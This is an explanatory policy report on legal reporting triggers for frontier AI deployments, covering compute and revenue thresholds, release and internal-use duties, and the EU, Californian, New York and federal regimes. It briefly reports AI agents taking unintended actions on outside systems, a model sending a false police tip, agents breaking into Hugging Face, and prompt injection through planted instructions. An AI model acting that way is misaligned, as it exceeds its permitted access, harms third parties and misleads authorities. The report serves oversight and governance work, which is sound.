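# Reporting thresholds for frontier AI deployments whose effects on others are uncertain

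## What a notification duty is and what can go wrong with it

A notification duty is a legal obligation to tell a public authority about something within a set time. Banks, hospitals and airlines have long had such duties. Since 2023, governments in the United States and Europe have written them for developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day. Depending on the law, a developer must notify the authority of a model, a deployment, or an event such as an accident. Deployment means making a model available for use, whether to the public, to selected customers or only within the developer (internal deployment). A trigger is the condition that makes notification mandatory. Some triggers are easy to apply because the developer can check them against its own records. Others depend on what a model does, or might do, to outsiders, and the developer may not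 know by the deadline whether they have been met.

Suppose a company is about to release an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own by operating software. Customers will use it to settle invoices, which requires it to log in to their suppliers' systems and change records there. The agent damaged nothing in 3,000 trial runs, and the company expects it to carry out a million tasks a month. If it does damage in a fraction r of its tasks, the chance of 3,000 clean runs is (1 − r)^3000, which stays above 5 per cent for every r up to roughly 1 in 1,000. The trial results are therefore consistent with anything from no damage to nearly a thousand damaging runs a month, even on the generous assumption that the suppliers' live systems behave like the test ones.

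Anything the agent does to the suppliers is an external effect, meaning a consequence of a deployment for people, companies or states that are neither its developer nor its customer. Must the company notify anyone before the release? The example is hypothetical but not far-fetched. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that the AI company Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on outside organisations' systems.

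### What notification is for

The most obvious purpose of a notification duty is early warning. A developer knows things about its agent that no ministry could find out alone. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) starts from this gap. If government experts learn early of a new cyber or biological capability, they can propose further tests or other measures before anyone is harmed.

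Emergency response needs a narrower and faster report. Once the agent has begun to corrupt suppliers' databases, somebody has to warn the remaining suppliers the same day, and the explanation can come later. Under California's law, developers report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but if death or serious injury is imminent, they must report much sooner to the appropriate police or public safety body (Kodama and Chen, 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*).

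A slow, complete report is more useful for learning than a quick one. The EU's Code of Practice therefore requires a final report with a root-cause analysis after the developer has resolved the incident. People can also learn from near misses, which are events that could have caused reportable harm but did not. In *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, Hoefer (2026) argues that, whereas an accident reveals a single failure, a collection of near misses can show which safeguard keeps almost failing.

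Reports also supply evidence for later rules. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, recommends collecting reports of harm after release, partly so that officials can see which risks existing agencies can handle under their current powers and where the law has a gap.

A single trigger is unlikely to serve all of these purposes equally well. A legislature that thinks only of emergencies will set the threshold high and learn little from close calls. If it wants statistics instead, it will collect many reports that don't need urgent attention. Whatever the purpose, reporting won't work unless the body that receives the reports can assess them. Kolt and colleagues say this body needs technical competence, legal authority and enough security to keep dangerous details from leaking, among other things, and they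 describe this as a capacity that governments have yet to build.

Under a licensing rule the developer must wait for permission, whereas under a notification duty it informs the authority and may go ahead. OpenAI openly argued for licensing in 2023, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frameworks by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). In 2026 the White House briefly considered making the most capable models pass a government review before release, then settled in June on a voluntary scheme. A needless licence requirement delays a product, while a needless notification takes some paperwork and some of the authority's attention, so a legislature can set the threshold for notification considerably lower. That argument holds only as long as reporting carries little burden or risk for the company. Hoefer points out that a candid report, with its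 account of what failed and what engineers knew, could be just as valuable to a plaintiff or a prosecutor.

Public disclosure has a different audience. A description of how the agent got past a supplier's login page is useful to an authority but dangerous to publish. Kolt and colleagues therefore propose sending details of training and planned models only to government, and sharing information on risks and safeguards with other developers and independent experts as well. California requires large developers both to publish their safety framework and to report incidents to the state. Telling the victim is a separate step, because the suppliers may learn nothing from a report that goes only to an emergency office.

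### What a trigger has to settle

Whatever the trigger, a company has to work out whether the law applies to the company, whether the event is of a kind that must be reported, and how sure it has to be before reporting.

Coverage usually depends on a scope threshold, a size test for developers and models. The test may measure revenue, spending, or training compute (the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train the model). Bommasani and colleagues call such thresholds imperfect but necessary. The invoice example shows why they are imperfect. California's and New York's laws place their obligations only on model developers, as CSIS notes, so a firm that rents another company's model for its agent doesn't have to report under either law, even if the agent ruins many databases. The model's developer may have to report the damage, but it may never hear of it.

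The event that triggers a duty to notify can be the release itself. A capability trigger depends on what a model has been shown to be able to do, such as break into protected networks. An effect-based trigger depends on harm that a deployment has done, or could do, to people outside the developer. A control-based trigger applies when the AI system breaks its operator's limits, whether or not an outsider is harmed. If the invoice agent opened a supplier's payroll files against instructions and changed nothing, a control-based trigger would cover the episode, but an effect-based one might well not.

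Specialists have not agreed on which of these counts as an "incident". *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines incidents by their effects, including both harm and near misses, and notes that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025. Three US federal agencies took a different approach in voluntary guidance in October 2026. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the guidance treats the AI system as the source of a "control incident", whereas ordinary cybersecurity treats a system as the target of an attack. California law requires reports of a "critical safety incident", and EU law requires reports of a "serious incident". California's law also relies on the term catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that one incident will cause more than a stated number of casualties or dollars in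 damage.

The degree of certainty that a notification duty requires gets less attention than its list of events, but it can matter more. Suppose the listed event is "the agent damages a supplier's records". If the duty begins only when damage is proven, the company has nothing to report on release day, but if the mere possibility is enough, practically everyone who releases an agent must notify. Reasonable suspicion falls between the two, and what counts as reasonable will depend on tests that the company itself chose to run. The required certainty also determines when the deadline for notifying starts to run. In California, it runs from the discovery of an incident. Hoefer recounts that an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026 and that the company detected it in late September, so a deadline like California's would not have started to run until then.

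### Two errors and four kinds of uncertainty

Over-reporting means sending an authority so many notifications it has no use for that they drain its attention. Volume is part of the definition because one pointless notification does no harm when the authority has few others to read. Under-reporting means failing to notify the authority of something it needed to know.

A company can lawfully leave an incident unreported. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in the summer of 2026, Californian officials said that the incident did not meet the state's mandatory reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* by GovAI, an AI governance research institute. GovAI regards this as a gap in the regime. If that is right, the fault lay in the threshold, and stricter enforcement would not have helped because no reporting rule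 had been broken. Under-reporting is also harder to measure than over-reporting, because unreported events cannot be counted. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* notes that AI firms often disclosed that summer's breakouts weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. This is good evidence of delay, but it doesn't show how many breakouts never became public.

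A loosely worded trigger can cause over-reporting and under-reporting at the same time. A nervous developer may file a report whenever harm is conceivable, while a bold one waits for proof. The authority then receives many trivial reports from the first and none from the second.

The company in the example hesitates because it faces several kinds of uncertainty, which call for different remedies. One kind is unknown probability, which the trial arithmetic illustrates. More testing helps with this. With 30,000 clean runs instead of 3,000, the upper bound falls from about a thousand damaging runs a month to about a hundred. The bound never reaches zero, and it is little guide to situations that the tests left out.

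Uncertainty about what caused a harm arises after the release. For example, a supplier's payment system might fail on a night when the agent changed a setting and an engineer installed an update. Further trials will not show which change caused the failure, but good logs might. This is why GovAI recommends that the law specify what data developers must preserve and require more reliable ways of attributing actions to agents. Causation can matter even when everyone agrees that the agent took the action. Under the federal guidance, an agent's action does not count as the primary cause of a control incident if the agent was following a hostile instruction planted in a document.

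The size of the effect can also be unknown. The company knows that the agent altered one price list, but not yet how many firms copied it. Finding out will take time and investigation, and the company may need the figure well before then if the law sets its reporting threshold in dollars or casualties.

The fourth kind is unclear legal meaning. A bright-line rule, such as a number of operations, is one that anyone can apply in advance, but the meaning of a vague standard, such as a requirement that harm be "serious", emerges case by case. A company might know exactly what its agent did, whom it affected and how much harm it caused, and still not know whether it must report. Testing and logging can reduce the developer's uncertainty about the facts, but only the legislature, the authority or a court can clarify the law. A complaint about "uncertain triggers" may therefore be aimed at the wrong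 party.

### The regimes and their legal status

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required developers of the largest models to tell the federal government about their training activities, who held the model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model), and the results of tests in which people attack a model to find its faults. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer can sign the Code of Practice as one way of complying, and those that decline, such as Meta, must demonstrate compliance by other means. In the United States, some states have acted before Congress. Under California's SB 53, a large developer that fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are similar, and SB 315 also requires outside audits.

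Two bills in Congress would create a federal notification duty. The first, the AI Incident Reporting Act, was introduced on 25 June 2026 (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). It would require reports to the Department of Commerce, which would also decide which models the duty covers (Gladewater Mirror, *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*). The broader FRONTIER Act followed on 23 July and combines incident reporting with independent audits (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). It would also bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control, and its sponsor hoped for a committee hearing in November (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Both bills lapse if Congress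 does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027. After the November elections, 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* still listed mandatory incident reporting among measures that might win large majorities, so it was not yet law.

The White House's position is harder to classify. On 29 September 2026, six AI companies signed an accord on audits and internal controls, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes as voluntary. Ten days later, after Anthropic's disclosures, the new Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI) declared that AI companies must disclose and remedy security incidents, as Curi, Caputo and Fried first reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (2026). The task force called this a national security obligation,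 but its statement specified no penalty or means of enforcement, according to Aydogan's *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (2026).

Later events weaken the claim that a duty already exists. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting, on 15 October, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Two days later its chairman, Jay Clayton, indicated in an interview that mandatory reporting was under consideration, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. In mid-November officials were still working on the reporting standards, CNA reported. That month they also urged agencies to limit companies' liability for cyber incidents for twelve months to encourage reports, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ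 عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, which relays Bloomberg's account. On this evidence, the October demand is political pressure that may be effective, but it is not yet a notification duty in the strict sense.

| Regime | Kind of instrument | Main dates | Status in December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | Presidential order | October 2023 to January 2025 | No longer in force | Bommasani and colleagues |
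| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Statute, plus a code that developers may sign | Act: June 2024. Code: signatories expected to comply from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | In force | CSIS; Kodama and Chen |
| California SB 53 | State statute | Signature September 2025; effect January 2026 | In force | CSIS; Kodama and Chen |
| New York RAISE Act | State statute | Signature December 2025; effect 1 January 2027 | Law, not yet in effect | CSIS; Kodama and Chen |
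| Illinois SB 315 | State statute | Approval by June 2026 | Law | CSIS; Saxena |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Federal bill | Introduction 25 June 2026 | Not law | PYMNTS |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Federal bill | Introduction 23 July 2026 | Not law | Ripon Advance; Saxena |
| Super Intelligence Force demand | White House statement | 9 October 2026 | No stated penalty; reporting standards still in preparation in November | Aydogan; CNA |

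If the company with the invoice agent trained its own large model and releases the agent in December 2026, it has to consult California's law and, if it sells in Europe, the EU's. From 1 January 2027, it also has to consult New York's. The federal government expects to hear from the company too, though no federal statute yet sets the timing.

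## Triggers based on the size of the model or the developer

A company knows its training compute, revenue and spending long before anyone knows how its model will behave. Most laws on frontier AI use these figures only to set which developers and models they cover, but size can also trigger the reporting requirement itself, as it did under Executive Order 14110.

### How a compute threshold works

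The usual measure is training compute. A developer can estimate it by multiplying the number of chips, their effective speed and the length of the training run. Suppose a company rents 30,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Together they perform 1.2 × 10^19 a second, so the total passes 10^26 operations after about 96 days. The company has to reserve the chips and electricity beforehand, so it knows roughly when it will cross the threshold and can plan to stop just short of it.

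Compute is used as a proxy for capability because of scaling laws, the observed pattern that a model's performance improves predictably with compute, data and parameters. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, call this relationship the bedrock of compute thresholds. Scaling laws don't show how much compute makes a model dangerous, and Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that no research finding singles out 10^26 operations. Supporters of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, chose that figure as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

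Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. The European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Executive Order 14110 set a threshold ten times higher, 10^26, to apply until the Department of Commerce defined a replacement. California's SB 53 also uses 10^26, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026), as did a Utah bill that died in the state senate in 2026, according to the same outlet's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

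Applying these thresholds requires deciding which operations count. Pistillo and Villalobos note that the executive order was unclear about fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on specialised data. They recommend counting it once it exceeds 15 per cent of the original training compute, because at about that level it produced a measurable gain of roughly 2 per cent in general performance. The issue has become more pressing as training methods have changed. When legislators first chose compute thresholds, the standard view was that about 99 per cent of the operations went into the initial training. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that by mid-2025 observers estimated the later stages' share at 10 to 20 per cent.

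The U.S. House of Representatives' *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (FRONTIER Act, 2026) counts the operations used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other substantial modification. Several cases remain open. When a developer uses one model to generate training data for another, it is unclear whether the operations spent on the data belong to the second model's total. Training runs often fail and restart from a saved point, which raises the question of whether to count the repeated work. A model that keeps learning after its release would have a total that keeps growing. These questions do not matter for a run at half the threshold, but at 95 per cent the counting rule decides whether the law applies, and two states with the same threshold could reach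 different answers.

### Revenue and spending tiers

A compute threshold does not reflect what a company can afford, so some laws also set a financial threshold and reserve the heavier duties for developers above it. SB 53, for example, requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework.

The FRONTIER Act has three tiers. Any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer". The two higher tiers depend on revenue and AI development spending over the previous 36 months, including those of affiliated companies. Spending counts regardless of how the company accounts for it, so a developer cannot leave a tier by reclassifying research as an investment. Companies in the higher tiers must also meet all the requirements of the lower tiers, as the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori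 Trahan's office explains.

| Law or bill | Size of the model | Size of the company | Main duties at this level | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above 10^25 FLOP (presumption) | No test | Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident monitoring | Pistillo and Villalobos |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Above 10^26 operations | No test | Reports to the federal government | Pistillo and Villalobos |
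| SB 53, upper tier | Above 10^26 operations | Annual revenue above $500 million | Published risk framework | Broadband Breakfast |
| FRONTIER Act, frontier developer | Above 10^26 operations | No test | Public report at each major release, incident reports | U.S. House of Representatives |
| FRONTIER Act, large | Above 10^26 operations | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion | Risk framework, yearly audit, registration, regular summaries of risks from internal use | U.S. House of Representatives |
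| FRONTIER Act, very large | Above 10^26 operations | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside body | U.S. House of Representatives |

The table lists the tiers in the July text. Trahan outlined a rewrite of the bill on 19 November, but its full text had not appeared ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

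Under the FRONTIER Act, a company must pass both financial tests to enter a higher tier. A laboratory that has spent $3 billion on research and sold nothing therefore stays in the lowest tier, with no duty to register or to summarise the risks of its internal models. It would also fall below SB 53's revenue threshold. Revenue is a poor guide to what an unreleased model can do, though it is a sensible measure of who can pay for an audit and gives some idea of how widely customers use a company's products.

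A revenue test can also delay coverage until it is too late for early warning. The AI Kill Switch Act, another House bill of July 2026, would apply to a system only if the computing used to train it cost more than $100 million and an operator offering it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A new system has earned nothing on the day of its release, so the bill would not cover it during the months when people know least about its effects.

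### How many models will cross the lines

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models each compute threshold will capture. They projected that the world's supply of computing for AI would grow about fourfold a year and assumed that 30 to 40 per cent of it would go into training models for release. They then divided that share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets. The middle columns count all models to date, and the last counts only those released in that year.

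| Year | Above 10^25 FLOP by year's end | Above 10^26 FLOP by year's end | Released that year, within a factor of ten of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

When Kumar and Manning published the forecast in April 2025, about 30 public models had passed 10^25 and only two had passed 10^26. The method reproduced the historical counts for 2020 to 2023 within its intervals. They regard this as considerable evidence for the method, but they had fitted it to data that included those years, which weakens the check. For 2024, which was outside the fit, it estimated 23 models above 10^25, and the actual count was 24, though they had supplied the size of that year's largest model themselves. The database lists only notable models, which biases the medians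 downwards.

The number of models in the forecast also differs from the number that carry legal duties for a company. The forecast includes some Chinese models that nobody will offer in Europe or America, and it leaves out companies that may acquire duties by modifying somebody else's model.

Kumar and Manning warn that growth on this scale could strain regulators, but a notification duty alone would be manageable. Their medians imply roughly 34 new models above 10^26 worldwide in 2028, and a small office could read one report for each. The strain is more likely to come from duties that take far more work per model, such as evaluations, or from a rule that requires a new report after every substantial modification, as the FRONTIER Act would.

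The last column of the table shows the effect of a threshold that moves with the largest training run. A regulator could note the largest existing model at the start of each quarter and, for the next three months, apply the duty to every new model with at least a tenth of its compute. The number of models covered each year would then stay at about 15 instead of climbing. Developers would find it harder to predict whether the duty applied to them, because that would depend on the size of their rivals' models, which the rivals may keep secret. The regulator would have to announce a figure in advance to restore this predictability, which is the main advantage of a size test. A moving threshold also rests on the assumption that a model becomes less worrying when somebody else trains a bigger one. That is reasonable if the concern is unfamiliar capabilities, which appear first at the frontier.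 But a model large enough to help a novice break into a hospital's network can still do so after larger models appear.

### Where size is a poor guide

Compute is evidence of capability, but capability only partly determines how a deployment affects outsiders. Developers have also found several ways to make compute a less reliable indicator of capability.

Developers can keep a model below a compute threshold through knowledge distillation, which means training a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reusing a model this way can reduce training compute by up to about 90%. A student that would have needed 5 × 10^26 operations from scratch might then need only 5 × 10^25, which is below the American thresholds. Pistillo and Villalobos propose that regulators correct for this reduction when calculating a model's compute. The correction would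 be rough because the estimates come from experiments designed for other purposes.

Developers can also use more compute when the model is running. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, reasoned at length before answering, and did better on many tasks the longer it ran. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normally efficient amount of compute at this stage can usually make up for about a hundredfold less training compute. On that estimate, a model trained with 10^24 operations could sometimes match one trained with 10^26, and none of the thresholds in the table above counts the extra operations. Because the extra compute has to be paid for on every task, this would make little sense for settling a million invoices, but more for breaking into a single valuable target.

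Merging models complicates the count of training computation. A developer can average the parameters of several specialised versions of a model, which takes almost no computation. Suppose the original model took 6 × 10^25 operations to train and each of two specialised versions took another 3 × 10^25. Each version's total is 9 × 10^25, below the American thresholds, but 1.2 × 10^26 operations went into the merged model. The FRONTIER Act's definition probably covers the merged model if one company did all the training, because it counts all later fine-tuning. Coverage is less clear if different companies trained the two versions, because the definition refers to modifications that "the developer" applies.

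A compute threshold does not account for how many copies of a model run. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that regulators should not assume that hundreds of small models working in parallel are safer than one large model. For ordinary damage to third parties, the number of tasks can easily matter more than the size of the model. If a small model damages records in one task out of 10,000 and performs 50 million tasks a month, it damages records 5,000 times a month. A model a hundred times larger with the same error rate, but only 10,000 tasks a month, does so once. The small model may well have a higher error rate, which would widen the gap.

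A threshold can cover too much as well as too little. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that three models will have been trained with more than 10^28 operations by the end of 2028. A company that trains a customer-service model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations that year could be more than 80 times below the frontier and still have the same basic duties as the leading developers. California's SB 1047 tried to limit this by adding a minimum training cost of $100 million, so that cheaper computing alone would not bring models under the law.

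OpenAI's o3-mini illustrates how a threshold can cover too little. It matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding within months of o1's release, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan think its training is unlikely to have exceeded 10^26 operations. Moving the threshold cannot correct both errors, because raising it would exempt the customer-service model but also more models like o3-mini. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them, so they could correct only excessive coverage.

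### When a proxy stops tracking its purpose

Laws often use an easily measured proxy for something hard to measure, as when a minimum driving age stands in for maturity. Such a rule can work despite individual errors as long as the proxy and the purpose stay correlated. That correlation can weaken without anyone intending it. OpenAI, for example, had good commercial reasons to build small reasoning models, which are cheaper to run, and would have had them even if no government had ever set a compute threshold.

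Size can also become a less reliable measure because developers respond to the rule, an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. If the threshold is 10^26 operations, a developer that planned a run of 1.05 × 10^26 can trim it by a twentieth, keep nearly all of the capability and avoid the duty to report. Companies planning mergers face a similar temptation where the duty to file depends on the size of the deal. Pistillo and Villalobos describe how developers could exploit the techniques above as legal loopholes, but they mainly discuss what is technically possible and do not show that evasion has become common.

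Periodic revision can restore a threshold that has become a poor proxy as technology changed. It helps less against deliberate avoidance, because companies will plan around the new number too. Rules on what counts toward the threshold are more useful against avoidance, such as a rule that adds a student model's compute to its teacher model's. Neither remedy makes compute a measure of a model's effects on others. Legislators chose these thresholds to find models that might enable a catastrophe, and even a perfect test for that would be a weak guide to smaller harms, such as corrupted invoices.

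### Regulating the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose basing the trigger on the company instead of the model. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American firms work at the frontier. Which firms are in this group and how much they spend change more slowly than their models do, and are easier for a legislator without technical training to follow.

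Another argument is that some risks don't arise from any single model. A thief might steal a valuable algorithm, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems, and no property of a particular model would reveal either danger. Models can also be more dangerous in combination. A developer might own a very capable agent that knows nothing about biological weapons and a weaker model that does, and regulators who examine each model separately could miss what the two can do together. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies with banks, whose products can suddenly become risky because of a failure elsewhere in the firm. A drug, by contrast, usually stays the same after it leaves the factory, so regulators can sensibly approve it as a product.

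A company test also closes most of the gaps described above for the companies it covers. A developer that must report on everything it does cannot avoid reporting by distilling a model, merging two or running a thousand small ones.

Techniques that save compute also save money, so a start-up that distils a capable model for $50 million would fall outside a $1 billion spending test, even if its model matched one from a company the test covers. The test is also imprecise. Its sample wording covers research with the "express or foreseeable aim" of producing abilities comparable to human cognition, so a firm with many AI projects would have to decide which budgets to include. Kumar and Manning, drawing on work by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, defend compute as a first filter because it correlates with capability and is easier to quantify than other inputs to AI development. Once a company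 is covered, the law must still specify which releases or events it has to report.

These are objections to using company size alone, which Ball and Ramakrishnan don't insist on. They accept that a law could use a model's size to select companies and then regulate the whole company. The FRONTIER Act partly does this, but its higher tiers cover only companies that have already crossed the compute threshold. A firm that spent $12 billion on models of 9 × 10^25 operations each would therefore be entirely outside the bill. A law that covered a developer if either its model or its budget was large enough would include both this firm and the start-up with a single enormous training run, though it would still miss the cheap distilled model.

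### The same agent on either side of the line

Suppose two companies build the invoice agent from the previous section. Company A trained the underlying model with 1.05 × 10^26 operations and Company B with 0.95 × 10^26. The two agents are otherwise identical, and each performs a million tasks a month. If each agent damages records in one task out of 10,000, each will harm its customers' suppliers about 100 times a month.

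If the FRONTIER Act were law in its July form, company A would have to publish a report on its model by the day of release and notify the government of any critical safety incident. Company B would have neither duty, even though the compute used to train the two models differs by only about 10 per cent, which is too little for any supplier to notice. European law would treat the companies alike, because both models were trained with far more than 10^25 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan's test would compare the companies' budgets instead of their training runs.

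If B improved the agent after the release with another 0.06 × 10^26 operations of reinforcement learning, its total would reach 1.01 × 10^26 and it would become a frontier developer. It would remain exempt if it achieved the same improvement by letting the agent compute for longer on each invoice.

The suppliers might gain little from A's report in any case. The report must cover the model's intended uses, its restrictions and A's assessments of catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A hundred corrupted invoice records a month fall far below those thresholds, so A could comply fully without the government learning that the agent was damaging suppliers' records.

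## Triggers based on release, internal use or a measured capability

Legislators have tied covered developers' reporting duties to points in a model's life, such as the start of training, release or a later modification. Some have proposed tying these duties to what developers find when they test the model.

### From the training plan to the release

The European Union requires the earliest notice. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing 10^25 operations, or of learning that its model will do so. Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should estimate total compute before the main training run and notify then if the estimate is above the threshold. A developer whose estimate is lower has to keep monitoring its compute, because further training, even after release, could take the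 model over the threshold.

The notice contains little beyond the amount of compute, to two significant figures, and how the developer estimated it. The developer can also argue that its model, despite its size, is not among the most advanced and so doesn't pose systemic risk. It can support that argument with forecast test scores but not with planned safeguards, and its obligations continue while the Commission decides. Article 52 of the AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. If the company with the invoice agent sent such a notice, officials would learn that a large model was coming but not how it might affect suppliers.

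In California, a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model that it intends to take above the threshold (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025), but it doesn't have to tell the state. New York's law will require large developers to register before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there. The register will identify developers but not the models they run internally (Kwon and Casper, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, 2026).

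California's main duty begins at release. By the day it deploys a new frontier model, the developer must publish a transparency report on its website giving the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. The developer doesn't have to send the report to anyone, including the state, so this is a duty to publish rather than to notify.

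Under the EU's Code of Practice, a developer prepares a more detailed Model Report when it places a model on the market. The report includes evaluation results and describes the model's capabilities. Signatories should also engage independent evaluators for each new frontier model. Kodama and Chen note that the Code recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days of access before release, and that a developer can skip the external evaluation if the new model counts as "similarly safe or safer".

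| Point in the model's life | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning or start of training | Notice within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass 10^25 operations | None | Registration of large developers |
| Release to others | Model Report | Public transparency report | Public transparency report |
| Later modification | Updated Model Report if capabilities change materially | New transparency report for a "substantially modified" version | Developer's own criteria for new disclosures |
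| Internal use | Disputed | Summary of risk assessments every three months (large developers) | Summary of risk assessments every three months (large developers) |
| Source | European Commission; Kwon and Casper | AGORA | Kwon and Casper |

### When a release begins and when it changes

SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. It excludes access whose primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. That exclusion is hard to apply when a company releases a model in stages. For example, five customers might spend a month using an invoice agent on real invoices and send the company feedback. The customers want their invoices settled and the company wants the feedback, so either could be the primary purpose. If the pilot counts as evaluation, the company can delay its transparency report until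 the general release, even though the customers' suppliers are already exposed to the agent's mistakes.

A free pilot would probably count as placing a model on the market under European law, which defines this as the first supply of the model on the Union market in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. Because only the first supply counts, the company does not place the model on the market again when it expands from five customers to five thousand, even though the number of suppliers at risk may have grown a thousandfold.

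Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A report that appears on release day therefore comes too late for officials to suggest further tests. The EU's notice before training leaves more time, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that open models with systemic risk are not exempt from it.

Other companies can modify a model once they have downloaded it, and the original developer may never learn that they did. The Commission treats a modifier as a provider, with duties of its own, only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, a modifier could use almost 3 × 10^25 operations and have no duty to notify. Pistillo and Villalobos recommended a threshold of 15 per cent, less than half the Commission's figure.

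A bill in the U.S. Senate (2026) defines a frontier model as one that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy or public safety. This definition suits open-weight models, since people other than the developer will modify them. However, it does not limit the cost or effort of the modification, so a great many models could meet it with enough further training.

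Sometimes a model's effects change although its parameters do not. The invoice company might begin with a model that only drafts payment letters and six months later give it passwords to suppliers' systems. This takes no training compute, but the model can now damage records. The Code of Practice lists access to additional tools and more computing at run time as reasons to update the Model Report. In California, disclosure depends on the developer's published safety framework, which must explain how the developer decides that a modification is substantial enough to disclose. If a customer connects the tools, the developer may not have made any change that either rule covers.

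Kwon and Casper point out another weakness in letting developers judge whether a change is material. A company can make a small change every day for two months and treat each one as immaterial, even if together they transform what the model can do.

### Models that never leave the company

Some of the most capable models may be used only inside the company that built them, at least for a time. Kwon and Casper describe internal versions that comply with any request, because employees are more trustworthy than anonymous users. The versions they describe can also run code on company servers or start training runs. Such a model can affect outsiders if it can reach the internet. But there are no customers to complain about it or independent researchers to examine it, so officials depend almost entirely on what the company tells them.

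California's definition of deployment excludes internal use, so developers don't have to publish a transparency report for it. A large developer instead sends the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. Periodic reports avoid the need to decide when internal deployment began, but they can be slow. If a model enters use the day after one summary, officials may not learn of it for nearly three months. They also receive the developer's conclusions without the underlying test data, and Kwon and Casper find no independent mechanism for checking those conclusions.

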